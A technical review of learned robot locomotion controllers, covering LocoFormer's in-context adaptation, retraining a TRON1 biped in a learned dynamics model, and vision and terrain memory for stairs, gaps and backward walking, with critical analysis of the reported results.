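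The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Scores varied between environments with a standard deviation of at most 0.19, which over 10,000 environments gives an uncertainty of about 0.002 in the mean. TRON1 alone accounts for two fifths of the gain. The policy might simply do better with a full memory than with an empty one, whatever the memory contains. Filling the memory with 5 seconds of history from a different robot would show whether this is so.

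The short-memory Transformer's result is harder to interpret because the model has less history than LocoFormer and also receives a description of the body. TRON1, the wheeled version of TRON1, and the Berkeley Humanoid account for about 80% of its deficit. On the other seven robots it averages 0.92, against LocoFormer's 0.96. Perhaps the descriptions of the first three contained values unlike any in training, in which case the description may have done more harm than the short memory. The team could have tested this by training LocoFormer with a 64-step memory and no description.

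### How much the GRU's low score shows

*LocoFormer* takes the GRU's 0.37 as evidence that architecture is important for controlling many bodies. A plausible reason is that a Transformer can look back at individual steps, while a GRU has only its fixed-size memory state. The AdA team found the same ranking with networks of equal size. When they let a recurrent network attend to its own stored states, it recovered most of the Transformer's advantage.

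But the GRU scored only 0.09 on the Unitree G1, a humanoid on which the specialist scored 1.00. With a score this low, the GRU may never have learned to control bipeds, rather than being unable to adapt. The team trained it "under the same setting" as LocoFormer, which may not suit a GRU. The GRU's score on the robots it trained on would show whether it failed to learn or failed to generalize.

GRUs can work well with many bodies. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for robots with two, three or four legs, using a GRU to summarize the history and a Transformer to process a description of the body. Training details can evidently matter as much as the choice of network. With the same architecture, the average return fell from 5.0 to 1.1 when the rewards were no longer scaled to each robot's number of joints and legs.

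*DexFormer 2.0* (2026) provides another counterexample, from robot hands. On combinations of hardware held out from training, a GRU succeeded in 31% of grasps and the original DexFormer in 14%. The new version, which has a 16-step Transformer-XL memory and information about the body, reached 51%. I therefore read the 0.37 as a result about one GRU under one set of training conditions. The pole-balancing experiments described later provide a better-controlled comparison of a Transformer and an LSTM.

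### Twice the training range

The team also tested randomly generated robots with the domain randomization ranges doubled. They ran 50,000 episodes for each amount of prior experience and measured how long a robot stayed up during a 6-second run. Robots from all four families survived longer when they had more time to adapt beforehand.

Doubling the ranges puts almost every robot outside the training range on at least one parameter. If the simulator draws values evenly, each parameter has a one in two chance of falling within its training range. For ten parameters, the chance that all of them do is 1 in 1,024. But about half of a typical robot's parameters still fall within the training range, so some of the improvement may come from identifying those.

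Survival time is also a lenient measure. A robot that stands still for 6 seconds gets the maximum score, and the training reward included a bonus just for staying up. The experiment shows that experience helps LocoFormer stay up in conditions outside its training range, but not how well it walks in them.

To see what changes inside the network, the team averaged the output of its second layer over 4,096 runs with four humanoids. The averages were similar during the first second and formed separate clusters by the fifth. As with Digit's terrain map, the clusters alone would prove little. Their slow separation is more interesting because it is consistent with the network gradually accumulating evidence, but it is also consistent with the robots starting in similar poses and then drifting into different gaits.

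### Locked knees, stilts and missing legs

The team ran the same network on four real Unitree robots: the humanoids G1 and H1, the quadruped Go2, and the Go2-W, which has wheels on its feet. They then altered the robots in ways that would make most controllers fail.

With one knee locked in software, the Go2 tipped forward, then shifted its weight back onto the other three legs and was walking after 2 to 3 seconds. A robot with stilts attached to its legs took a few unsteady steps, then adjusted when and where it placed its feet. The Go2-W switched from rolling to walking when its wheels stopped responding and went back to rolling when they worked again.

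The most drastic case was a quadruped whose lower legs the team had cut off, which removed four joints. At first it only stepped in place. After 7 to 8 seconds it began to swing its thighs widely and moved forward on the stumps. (A figure caption in the paper gives the delay as tens of seconds.)

In one example of LocoFormer's memory lasting across falls, the team started a quadruped upright on its hind legs, which have no ankle motors and each touch the ground at a single point. The robot fell in the first trial, but by the third it walked stably and withstood pushes.

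These conditions differ a good deal in how new they were:

| Condition | What training covered | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the ten simulated robots | Many similar bodies | New combination, roughly within range |
| Berkeley Humanoid and G1 | Neither robot's exact joint geometry | New kind, though a mild one |
| Doubled randomization | Half of each range | Values outside the range |
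| Stilts | Legs much shorter relative to the body | Value outside the range |
| Wheels that stop responding | Wheeled and legged robots, but no change from one to the other | New kind of event between familiar bodies |
| Locked knee | Varied joint limits, but no three-legged robots | New kind, perhaps partly familiar |
| Lower legs cut off | No such bodies | New kind |
| Quadruped on its hind legs | Bipeds of many designs | Unclear, since it depends on whether any lacked ankle motors |

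The locked knee is closer to the training conditions than it looks, because training varied the joint limits widely and a locked knee is the extreme case of a knee with a narrow range. The wheels are a milder test of memory than the change of gait suggests, because the controller can detect a wheel that does not turn when commanded within a step or two, as with Kyon's dead motor.

A body that changes during a run was certainly new to the policy, and the *LocoFormer* project page lists this as a cause of failure. Properties such as the centre of mass stayed fixed throughout each training episode, and the controller may not adapt fast enough when they change suddenly. We should expect this, because if the body never changes within an episode, old evidence is as good as new, and training doesn't reward the policy for discarding it.

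But the Go2 with the locked knee was walking again after 2 to 3 seconds, when about half of the 255 stored steps were still from before the knee locked. Either the network gave more weight to recent steps, or the recovery depended mostly on the robot's current posture and needed little memory.

The robot's response to cut legs is the best candidate for adaptation through long memory, because its behaviour changed so late. A memoryless policy would act the same in the eighth second as in the first if the robot were in the same state. But the state may have changed, since stepping in place could by chance have built up into a wide swing that kept itself going. The team could test whether memory was responsible by wiping it once the robot is moving well. If the robot then went back to stepping in place for another 7 seconds, memory would clearly be the cause.

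Skild AI also reports that a specialist controller flipped over when its robot lost its lower legs. The controller had trained on only one body, which could explain the failure as easily as a lack of memory could.

### One success on the third trial

*LocoFormer* describes the hardware cases in words and videos, without the number of attempts or the success rates. This is a particular problem for the robot on its hind legs, because a single sequence of two failures followed by a success is weak evidence of learning from falls. A controller that learns nothing between trials and succeeds in one attempt out of three would produce exactly that sequence 15% of the time, and would succeed at least once within three attempts 70% of the time.

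The simulations make the team's account more credible. TRON1 also lacks ankles, and its average over 1,000 environments rose from 0.87 to 0.96 after 5 seconds of experience. To test the account on the real robot, the team could repeat the three trials many times, clearing the memory before each trial in half of the sequences. If the third trial went better only when the memory was intact, the earlier falls must have helped.

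By comparison, *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* reports success counts from ten trials per condition on a real Go2. With a 5 kg payload, the adaptive controller succeeded in five trials and the controller without adaptation in none. With the joints of one leg restricted to 30% of their range, the adaptive controller succeeded in eight trials and the other in two. These are large improvements, but a video of one good run would not have shown the adaptive controller's five failures with the payload.

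One objection to LocoFormer's approach, from the same study, is that learning actions directly from history requires several seconds of history and resource-intensive training. In the study's simulations, explicit estimates from 0.4 seconds of history generally led to better walking than a policy that mapped history directly to actions. However, that policy had only a short window and controlled only one type of robot, so the result is weak evidence about a long memory trained on many bodies.

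Nobody outside Skild AI appears to have reproduced LocoFormer's results. A third-party open-source implementation exists, but its developers label it a work in progress.

### What it costs

Reproducing LocoFormer would take a lot of computation, since training it took about 500 times as much as training a specialist. A company with ten robot models would use 50 times as much computation on LocoFormer as on ten specialists, and the two would be equal at 500 models. The team calculates only 0.005 of a specialist's training per robot, but this divides the total among 100,000 simulated robots, which nobody needs controllers for. The case for using the extra computation rests on LocoFormer's ability to adapt to damage and to bodies that don't exist yet.

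Smaller versions may be good enough for some purposes. The team trained several with fewer processors or fewer layers, including a six-layer network trained for 28 hours, and still saw clear signs of adaptation. Oh and colleagues trained their multi-body policy in 2.7 days on a single graphics card, but that policy needs a file describing each robot.

The team names two main limitations: the cost, and the need for people to design the robot generator by hand. Designing it by hand was feasible for legs and wheels, where engineers know roughly which designs are possible, but may be much harder for other skills.

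Skild AI has since turned to manipulation. In *Introducing S1* (August 2026), the company claims that its S1 model can carry out unfamiliar tasks after receiving one video demonstration in its context. It reports a per-step success rate of 66% on an internal benchmark, against 9% for a version given instructions in words.

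## A biped with a heavy load and an oiled floor, where history is compared with retraining

TRON1, the biped on which LocoFormer gained most from its memory, has point feet and weighs about 19 kg. Its manufacturer, LimX Dynamics, lists a maximum load of 10 kg in *LimX Tron1 Specifications*. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, a team that included LimX researchers loaded it with 15 kg in one test and had it walk on an oiled floor in another. They retrained its policy for each condition. In simulation, they compared the result with several other policies, including one trained with RMA, which adapts from history with fixed weights.

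### Retraining inside a learned model

Reinforcement learning on the real robot would take too long, so the team trained a neural network to predict how the robot moves in the new condition, then retrained the policy using that network as a simulator.

A policy first learns to walk in an ordinary simulator, with loads of −1 to 3 kg and friction coefficients of 0.4 to 1.2. A privileged teacher and a student that receives past observations learn at the same time and share the network that outputs the actions. The simulated walks also train a dynamics model, which never controls the robot. It is a causal Transformer that predicts the robot's next state from the last 16 states and actions, a window of 0.32 seconds, the same length as Digit's.

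The robot then walks in the new condition for about 30 minutes, or 90,000 steps. The team picked 20 policies for this from 320 versions saved during the earlier training, so that the data would include clumsy walking as well as good walking. A model trained on data from a single finished policy predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed at once. In a test under ordinary simulated conditions, with the data fixed at 40,000 steps, the retrained policy reached a normalized return of 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with data from 50 and 0.90 with data from 320.

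Next, the team trains the dynamics model further on the new data, minimizing its error over several steps:

L = (1/K) · Σ ‖x̂ₜ₊ₖ − xₜ₊ₖ‖², summed over k = 1 to K

Here x is the recorded state, x̂ is the predicted state, and K is the number of steps predicted. The model must base each prediction on its own earlier ones, as it will when the policy trains inside it. This update reduced the typical error in predicted forward speed from 0.49 to 0.11 m/s under the load, and from 0.15 to 0.085 m/s on the slippery floor.

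Finally, the policy practises inside the model, and the robot is no longer needed. Each imagined walk lasts 100 steps, or two seconds. The reward at each step is the usual walking reward minus a penalty for uncertainty:

r = r_task − σ

The model makes several predictions of the next state, and σ measures how much they disagree. The penalty discourages the policy from exploiting motions that the model predicts badly. The method is quite sensitive to its settings. Without the penalty, success on a slippery floor dropped from 94% to 78%. With imagined walks of 20 seconds instead of two, success dropped to 13% because the prediction errors accumulated.

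Li (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, had already used only recorded data to train robot policies inside a learned model with an uncertainty estimate. The TRON1 team instead starts with a policy that can already walk and only needs to correct it for one new condition.

### Success rates under the load and on the slippery floor

The team trained the policies in one simulator, Isaac Sim, and compared them in another, MuJoCo. Each policy walked for 1,000 seconds and received a new random speed command every 10 seconds. The success rate is the share of these 10-second segments that the policy completed without failure. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

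| Policy | Loads in training | Friction in training | Success with 15 kg | Success at friction 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | −1 to 3 kg | 0.4 to 1.2 | 3 ± 2% | 54 ± 13% |
| Wide randomization | −1 to 20 kg | 0.05 to 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| RMA | −1 to 20 kg | 0.05 to 1.5 | 70 ± 26% | 95 ± 5% |
| System identification | Estimated from the data | Estimated from the data | 96 ± 6% | 0% |
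| Retrained in the learned model | Narrow range, then the data | Narrow range, then the data | 97 ± 1% | 99 ± 1% |

Each segment lasts only ten seconds, and these differences matter more over longer runs. If failures are independent, a policy that completes 70% of its segments gets through a full minute 12% of the time, while one that completes 97% does so 83% of the time.

The policy trained with wide randomization got its zeros for walking in a deep crouch, on its knees, rather than for falling. The crouch kept the robot's centre of mass low, but the team required upright walking and counted it as failure. The reward they list does little to prevent crouching. A trunk 0.2 m too low reduces the reward by only 1.0 × 0.2² = 0.04, and each knee that touches the ground reduces it by another 0.25, while following the commanded speed adds up to 1.5. The crouch is an extreme case of a robust policy's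 caution. RMA was trained on the same ranges and mostly walked upright, as we would expect if it could use its estimate of the conditions to be less cautious when caution was unnecessary.

Both test conditions lie outside the narrow policy's range, but the load is much further outside than the friction. The load is 12 kg above a range that spans 4 kg, the same numbers as in the earlier example of an ideal learner whose estimate could not rise above 3 kg. The friction is 0.15 below a range that spans 0.8. This may be why the policy still completed about half its segments on the slippery floor but almost none under the load.

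The narrow policy must have collapsed under load because it sent the wrong commands. The team attributes the collapse to a lack of torque capacity, but the retrained policy carried the same load in the same simulated robot with less torque on average (28 N·m against 31).

System identification used the same kind of data in a simpler way. The team searched for the added mass and friction coefficient that best reproduced the recorded motion, then trained a policy in an ordinary simulator with those values. Under the load, this policy succeeded about as often as the one retrained in the learned model, so most of the gain evidently came from training for the right weight. The policy retrained in the learned model did, however, follow its speed commands more closely and use 25% less power.

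### What a wide training range costs

RMA's training range included both test conditions, so its 70% under the load has a different cause from the narrow policy's 3%. The team attributes RMA's result to the caution that training on a wide range encourages. Because of the same concern, *LoopSR* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposes refining policies continuously after deployment.

An adaptive policy could learn the best gait for every load in a wide range if it could identify the load exactly and train for as long as necessary. In practice, its estimate is imperfect, so it has to choose actions that would also be tolerable under somewhat different loads. A wider range also leaves less training near any one load. If the simulator draws loads evenly between −1 and 20 kg, fewer than 10% of the training worlds have a load within 1 kg of the one in the test.

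It is hard to tell from these results how much the wide range hurts performance, partly because RMA's three training runs differed so much. With 100 segments per run, each success rate is a whole percentage, and only two sets of three fit the published mean and standard deviation: 42, 75 and 93%, or 47, 65 and 98%. In either case, one RMA policy did nearly as well as the retrained ones, while another failed in more than half its segments. Three runs that vary this much are too few to establish that RMA is worse on average, but they suggest that it is less reliable.

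Some of the shortfall may also arise because RMA's walking policy is trained on the true summary of the conditions but runs on an estimate of it. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this problem on a simulated Cassie in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*. RMA's average return was 274, compared with 340 for a policy with privileged information. Training the walking policy further on the imperfect estimates raised its return to 336, closing 94% of the gap. This test used only ten episodes, but the same extra training might have helped RMA on TRON1 without narrowing the range.

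The retrained policy also had the advantage of training on data from MuJoCo, where the test took place, whereas RMA had trained only in Isaac Sim. Retraining could therefore correct for differences between the simulators as well as for the extra weight. Testing RMA under the same load in Isaac Sim would show how much of its shortfall comes from the change of simulator.

The team could separate the remaining explanations by giving RMA's walking policy the true summary of the conditions instead of the estimate. If the policy still completed only 70% of its segments, the cause would be the wide range or the training. If it completed 97%, the cause would be the estimate from history.

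On the slippery floor, the wide range reduced performance very little. RMA succeeded in 95% of segments and the retrained policy in 99%, and their errors in following the commanded speed were almost the same (0.28 and 0.27 m/s). RMA used 18% more power than the retrained policy. Removing these differences would take half an hour of data, which few engineers would gather for a floor that the robot crosses once.

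### Why the friction estimate was wrong

System identification failed on the slippery floor because it estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. The policy was trained for a floor with much more grip, and it failed in every segment.

The friction coefficient has no effect on the motion until a foot slips. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain*, explain how this can stall a search for the coefficient. If a simulated foot stays put with a coefficient of 0.4, it also does so with 0.89, and the predicted motion is identical. If the real foot slips, both predictions are wrong by the same amount, so a search that makes small changes to the coefficient cannot tell whether to raise or lower it.

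Kim and colleagues solve this by softening the friction law when they calculate how the force depends on the coefficient. In the standard law, a foot in contact either stays still or feels the maximum friction force. They replace it with:

‖v‖ · (μ²N² − ‖F‖²) = ρ

Here v is the foot's sliding velocity, μ the friction coefficient, N the force pressing the foot to the ground, F the sideways force and ρ a small positive number. If ρ were zero, one of the two factors would have to be zero, which is the standard law. With ρ above zero, the foot always slides a little, so a change in μ always has some effect and the search can correct an estimate that is too high. In a test of the method, a real quadruped estimated friction from its own joint and body sensors as it walked.

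This does not fully explain the result on TRON1. The team used CMA-ES, a search method that tries many scattered values instead of following a gradient, so it should have been able to jump to a lower coefficient. Perhaps no coefficient in the simulator reproduced the recorded motion well.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe this limitation in general terms in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. They show that changing a simulator's parameters is equivalent to adding a torque at each joint, and that the simulator's equations determine the form that torque can take. If the difference between the simulator and the real robot has another form, such as complicated friction inside the gears, no choice of parameters can match it. They instead widen the training by adding torques from a small neural network whose weights change at random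 in every episode.

Lee advises engineers to identify the important properties first and then randomize around the remaining uncertainty. TRON1's failure on the slippery floor is a good argument for randomizing. The narrow policy also trained on much better grip than it had in the test, but its training range of grip extended down to 0.4, and it completed 54% of its segments.

### Whether the narrow policy read its history

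The narrow policy's failures are evidence about in-context adaptation only if the policy had a history to adapt from. It probably did on the real robot, where the team compared the pre-trained policy before and after retraining. Only the student version can run on a robot, and its encoder reads past observations, including past actions.

The simulated comparison is less clear, because the team defines the narrow and wide baselines only by their training ranges. If the wide baseline had also been a student of this kind, it would have closely resembled RMA, which also trains a history encoder to match a privileged one. It would then be strange for one to walk on its knees while the other completed 95% of its segments upright, so the simulated baselines may have had no history encoder.

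The real robot is thus the better evidence that reading history does not make a policy work far outside its training range, though it does not rule out adaptation somewhat beyond that range. In simulation, Kumar, Li and colleagues' Cassie policies stayed stable at a friction coefficient of 0.2, although training went no lower than 0.3. A robust policy without the adaptation module needed at least 0.3. LocoFormer also benefited from experience when its designers doubled the ranges.

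None of the policies in the TRON1 comparison was a Transformer that adapts in context. The team argues that history-based controllers, including LocoFormer, struggle to infer the physical conditions under severe disturbances. But RMA was the only established history-based method they tested, and it did well on the slippery floor.

### Five trials on the real robot

On the real TRON1, the narrow policy failed in all five trials under the load and all five on oil. After retraining, the robot succeeded in four of five trials under the load and all five on oil. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the success rates are very uncertain. At the 95% confidence level, five successes in five trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

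The team did not run RMA, system identification or the widely randomized policy on the robot, so history and retraining were compared only in simulation. RMA has handled heavy loads on a real quadruped, which gives some reason to think it could have handled them on this robot too.

### When the conditions change in the middle of a walk

A robot that steps onto oil halfway across a room cannot stop to collect half an hour of data. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* gives a rough idea of how long a robot has to adapt. A real Go2 carrying 5 kg failed after about 4 seconds on average when its policy assumed no load, and after about 10 seconds when the policy estimated the load from history. When someone placed the load on the robot mid-walk, the estimate settled in 0.4 seconds, and the robot then lowered its trunk and kept each foot on the ground for longer. Training had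 covered loads of up to 7 kg, so the robot was adapting within its training range.

The estimate has to keep changing as conditions do. In a simulated test on Cassie, Kumar, Li and colleagues froze the estimate after the first time step. The average return dropped from 336 to 159, and the average time before a fall dropped from 14 to 7 seconds. The robot had hardly moved when the estimate was frozen, so the estimate was probably poor, and the test therefore exaggerates the value of updating a good one.

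Methods that need new data do badly when conditions change quickly. In the original RMA study, Kumar and colleagues included a method that uses 40,000 steps of fresh experience to search for the best summary of the conditions. In simulated trials where the conditions kept changing, it succeeded 42% of the time, the lowest rate of all the controllers. The TRON1 comparison favoured retraining in this respect, because the load and the floor stayed the same throughout.

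*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining the policy but still requires data collection. It updates only a learned dynamics model, which it uses to plan the robot's movements as it walks. The paper tests this on a quadruped with plastic-wrapped feet walking up a Teflon-covered slope. The model reads half a second of history, but before the update it predicted a firm foothold where the foot then slipped. After training on real data, it predicted the slip correctly. Here, too, retraining corrected an error that history alone had not.

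| Approach | Preparation | After the conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Robust policy | Training range that covers the condition | Nothing, but the gait is always cautious |
| Adapting from history | Training range that covers the condition | Less than a second of walking |
| Planning with an updated model | Policy and dynamics model from simulation | 15 to 30 minutes of data, further training, and a powerful computer for planning |
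| Retraining in a learned model | Policy and dynamics model from simulation | About 30 minutes of data, then further training |

The simulated success rates give a rough estimate of how long a condition must last before retraining leads to fewer total failures than RMA. Suppose that during the 30 minutes of data collection, the robot fails as often as the narrow policy did. Under the load, it would fail in about 174 of 180 segments, compared with 54 for RMA. The retrained policy then fails about 27 fewer times per 100 segments than RMA, so it makes up for the extra 120 failures after about 73 minutes of walking. On the slippery floor, the difference is only 4 per 100, and making up for the extra failures takes about five hours. Retraining therefore suits a robot that will carry the same heavy equipment for months much better than one that occasionally walks on a wet floor.

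A robot could try to avoid most of those failures by walking with a history-based policy while it gathers data for retraining. But data from a single competent policy are too uniform, and led to wrong predictions from the dynamics model in the team's test. The robot would still have to try some worse ways of walking, preferably with someone there to catch it if it falls.

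## Stairs and stepping stones, which a blind controller cannot sense in time

A heavy load or an oiled floor affects a robot at every step, so after a short walk its history contains evidence of it. A gap half a metre ahead has no effect on the joints or the trunk until a foot comes down over it. Until then, a blind controller receives the same readings as it would on an identical floor without the gap, so it has no basis for sending different commands. This is true of any sequence model with any context window, because the information is not in its input.

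Stairs cause the same problem. Pan and colleagues point out that a leg can be in much the same position just before it meets flat ground, the edge of a stair or an irregular foothold, although each needs a different response.

### How many decisions remain after contact

In the gait planner of Cha and colleagues, a humanoid walking at 0.8 m/s stands on one leg at a time and takes a step every 0.5 seconds. If a blind controller uses this gait and makes a decision every 20 milliseconds, it makes 25 decisions per swing. During each swing, the body moves 0.4 m and the swinging foot moves 0.8 m, so the foot averages 1.6 m/s.

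If a foot lands on a slope, the next few readings show the tilt. The slope is still there when the other foot lands 25 decisions later, so the controller has plenty of time to adjust.

If the toe hits a stair 0.3 seconds into the swing, the controller has chosen 15 actions without any sign of the stair and has 10 left before the planned landing. That leaves little time to react, but the other leg is still supporting the robot, which can put the foot down in front of the stair and try again. Digit gets over steps this way, lifting its leg higher after a collision.

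Over a gap, the controller makes all 25 decisions before the foot reaches the height where the ground should be. Suppose the foot is then over the middle of a 60 cm gap. The nearest edge is 30 cm away, and reaching it at 1.6 m/s takes 0.19 seconds, or about nine decisions. If the rear foot has already left the ground, the body falls ½ · 9.81 · 0.19² ≈ 0.18 m in that time, leaving the foot well below the edge it has to step onto.

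Keeping the rear foot on the ground prevents the free fall, but the robot still tips. Ly, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-ful*, use a standard model in which a balance error grows over a time T by this factor:

e^(ω₀T), with ω₀ = √(g / z₀)

Here g is gravitational acceleration and z₀ is the height of the centre of mass. If z₀ is 0.7 m, ω₀ is about 3.7 per second, so the error doubles every 0.19 seconds, which is the same nine decisions.

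Running the policy ten times as often would only fit more commands into the same 0.19 seconds. Walking slowly would help more, because the robot could keep its weight on the rear foot while it feels for the ground with the front one. This works only at speeds where the robot can balance on one leg while it searches.

### What the first stair reveals about the next

Stairs are easier than gaps for a blind robot partly because they are regular. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) describes a quadruped climbing stairs with its terrain sensor obstructed. The robot hit the first riser, revised its estimate of the terrain, changed its gait and climbed the rest. With the sensor clear, it climbed without unintended contact with the risers.

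After the first collision, a controller trained on staircases can treat step height as a hidden parameter that will probably stay the same for a while. This prediction fails where the stairs end. In *CAP* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid with its camera covered climbed four stairs onto a flat floor, then took another high step as if there were a fifth stair. A version trained without deliberate corruption of its visual memory took two extra high steps.

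With its camera fully covered, the same robot succeeded in all five trials on stairs but in none of the 15 on a platform, a gap and a mixed course. With a clear view, it succeeded in all 20. Training may have contributed to these failures, because it included complete loss of vision on stairs but not on platforms or gaps. Even without that difference, a blind controller would probably struggle at gaps because it cannot sense them in time. In an earlier quadruped study, *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022), a blind policy failed completely on gaps and stepping stones, while a policy with a depth camera crossed every gap of up to 26 cm and succeeded on 94% of difficult stepping stones.

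Even on stairs, a blind humanoid policy succeeded only about 52% of the time in the simulations of *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026).

### RPL, a Transformer with two depth cameras

A robot walking at 0.8 m/s can make about 62 decisions before it reaches a stepping stone that its camera sees 1 m ahead. *RPL* (Zhang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of preview on a G1 that walks forward and backward, with one depth camera at the front and one at the back.

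Zhang and colleagues first trained four privileged teachers in simulation, one each for slopes, stairs up, stairs down and stepping stones. Each teacher received an exact map of the terrain heights around the robot. A single student then learned to match their actions using depth images of 48 by 27 pixels and the last five readings from the robot's body. The student is a Transformer, but the researchers credit its attention with combining the camera views. The five body readings cover only a tenth of a second, so the student has little chance to infer hidden parameters from them.

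Two additions to the training made a large difference. The first scales each camera's features according to the direction of travel:

δ = σ(k · (v · n − v₀))

Here v is the commanded velocity, n is the direction the camera faces, v₀ is a speed threshold and k is the sharpness of the transition. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the robot walks forward, δ is near 1 for the front camera and near 0 for the rear camera, so stepping stones behind the robot do not disturb it on the stairs. The second addition covers the sides of the training images with noise, which prepares the policy for narrower stairs than it trained on.

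In simulation, the full policy completed the course in all ten trials in each direction. Without the camera scaling, it completed none of the ten forward trials and two of the ten backward trials. Without the side noise, it completed two forward and none backward. All these versions matched the teachers' actions about equally well by the end of training, so a low imitation error did not guarantee that the policy could complete the course.

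The real course was 50 m long, with a 20-degree slope, two staircases and square stepping stones 25 cm wide with 60 cm gaps between them. Zhang and colleagues ran ten trials, five of them with a 2 kg payload, and ended a trial at the first misstep. The robot succeeded in six trials, three with the payload and three without. The 95% confidence interval for this 60% success rate is about 26% to 88%. A successful trial covered about 200 m, or 500 steps of 40 cm, so a 60% success rate corresponds to roughly one misstep per 1,000 steps.

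| Cause of failure | Without payload | With 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Foot landed near the edge of a stepping stone | 1 | 1 |
| Foot landed near the side edge of the staircase | 1 | 0 |
| Payload swung on its hook | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four failures were precision errors. The robot's foot is 21 cm long, and even a centred landing leaves only 2 cm of stone at each end. A camera tilted by 3 degrees, the largest pitch error in training, misplaces a stone 1 m away by at least 5 cm. Zhang and colleagues suggest a stricter penalty for landing near edges.

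The swinging payload is a different problem, because its effect on balance is a hidden parameter that terrain cameras do not measure. The payload shifted the robot's centre of mass further than the forces in training had. A longer body history might help. If the load hangs 25 cm below the hook, it takes about a second to swing back and forth, and five readings cover less than a tenth of that time.

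### Remembering ground that has left the camera's view

A robot may need to remember ground it has already seen, because that ground can be out of view by the time a foot lands on it. *FootQuery* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which a G1 was about to step on a spot that was outside the current image but had been visible 0.42 seconds earlier. Its policy keeps eight depth images from the last 1.4 seconds, predicts where each foot will land, and uses attention to look up that spot in the older images. In simulation, removing this lookup reduced success from 94% to 34% on 50 cm gaps and from 91% to 36% on 50 cm platforms, but only from 87% to 74% on the highest stairs. An earlier method without the lookup also reached 94% on the gaps, so the lookup is not the only way to cross them.

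Walking backward with only a forward camera requires a much longer memory, at least on difficult terrain. Stairs alone are a poor test of that memory. *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a humanoid that walks backward on stairs without a rear view, using only the current depth image and 0.08 seconds of body history. Its camera may still see the stairs it has just left, which would suggest the height of the next one.

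Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Forward to Walk Backward*, used gaps and high steps instead. Their robot, a small quadruped called the Lite3, walks forward over an obstacle course and then returns backward. One network takes in depth images and body readings, updates a memory and outputs a map of the terrain heights around the robot, including behind it. The walking policy uses this map to choose actions.

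### A memory that corrects itself

The memory is a table of numbers, S, of fixed size. At each step, the network computes a key k, which acts like an address, and a value v, the content to store there. It then updates the table by what is known as the delta rule:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β · (v − Sₜ₋₁k) · kᵀ

The memory currently returns Sₜ₋₁k for that address, so the bracket is the error in the stored content. The network sets β, between 0 and 1, to control how much of the error to correct. To read the memory, it multiplies S by a query, which works like a key.

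Suppose the memory returns a height of 10 cm for some address, and the new value is 20 cm. With β = 0.8, the stored height becomes 10 + 0.8 × (20 − 10) = 18 cm. Content at unrelated addresses does not change. A memory that only adds new content would store 10 + 20 = 30 cm. A memory with a forgetting gate shrinks old content over time. At 50 steps a second, losing 1% per step would leave less than 1% of the old content after ten seconds.

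Luo and colleagues compared the delta rule with an LSTM and Transformer-XL, keeping the rest of the controller the same. They trained all three on ten seconds of walking forward followed by ten seconds backward. The table gives simulated success rates on the hardest test terrain, with steps of up to 64 cm and gaps of up to 88 cm.

| Memory | 10 s forward, 10 s back | 30 s forward, 10 s back | 20 s forward, 20 s back |
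|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | 75.0% | 72.1% | 30.4% |
| Delta rule with forgetting gate | 46.7% | 46.5% | 8.8% |
| Addition only | 68.9% | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| LSTM | 25.7% | 29.7% | 3.8% |
| Transformer-XL | 16.7% | 15.5% | 1.9% |

A robot that walks forward for 30 seconds and then back for ten needs to remember only the last third of its outward path. Storing the rest overloaded the memory that only adds new information, but hardly affected the memory that uses the delta rule.

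Returning for 20 seconds requires the controller to use older memories and cross more obstacles. If the second ten seconds were as safe as the first, the delta rule would succeed in about 0.75² = 56% of trials. It succeeded in 30%, so the older memories were probably less accurate. In a longer test that began with 30 seconds of walking forward, no controller succeeded in more than 11% of trials on this terrain.

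Luo and colleagues limited Transformer-XL's training window to 4.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 seconds for the other controllers, because its stored states take up so much graphics memory during training. A robot walking backward along its path at constant speed needs memories at least twice as old as the time since it reversed, so after 2.4 seconds it needs some from outside Transformer-XL's window. The other controllers could carry a fixed-size state from one training window to the next. Because of these differences, Transformer-XL's low score does not show that attention is bad at remembering terrain.

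On the real Lite3, the delta-rule controller jumped backward across gaps and onto high steps, on courses up to about 8 m long. Luo and colleagues give no success counts for these runs, but they mention occasional failures on seemingly simple terrain and say that nothing guarantees how far back the memory reaches.

### Terrain memory and hidden parameters

The Lite3 and the RMA quadruped both use their history with fixed weights. The Lite3's controller has to remember where its camera saw the gap, whereas the RMA controller has to infer the load it is adjusting to from the robot's motion.

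Unlike a load the robot carries, a gap stays in place as the robot moves, so a terrain memory must track the robot's own movement. This ability is separate from long-term recall. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that S4 and Mamba, two recent recurrent designs with very good long-term recall, were even worse than standard recurrent units at remembering landmark positions as the viewpoint changed.

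As a robot walks further, its estimate of a load tends to improve because it has more readings to average, but its memory of where terrain features are becomes less accurate. If it misjudges the distance it has moved by 2%, then after walking 4 m forward and 4 m back, its remembered position for a gap near the start could be off by 16 cm, enough to put a foot over the edge.

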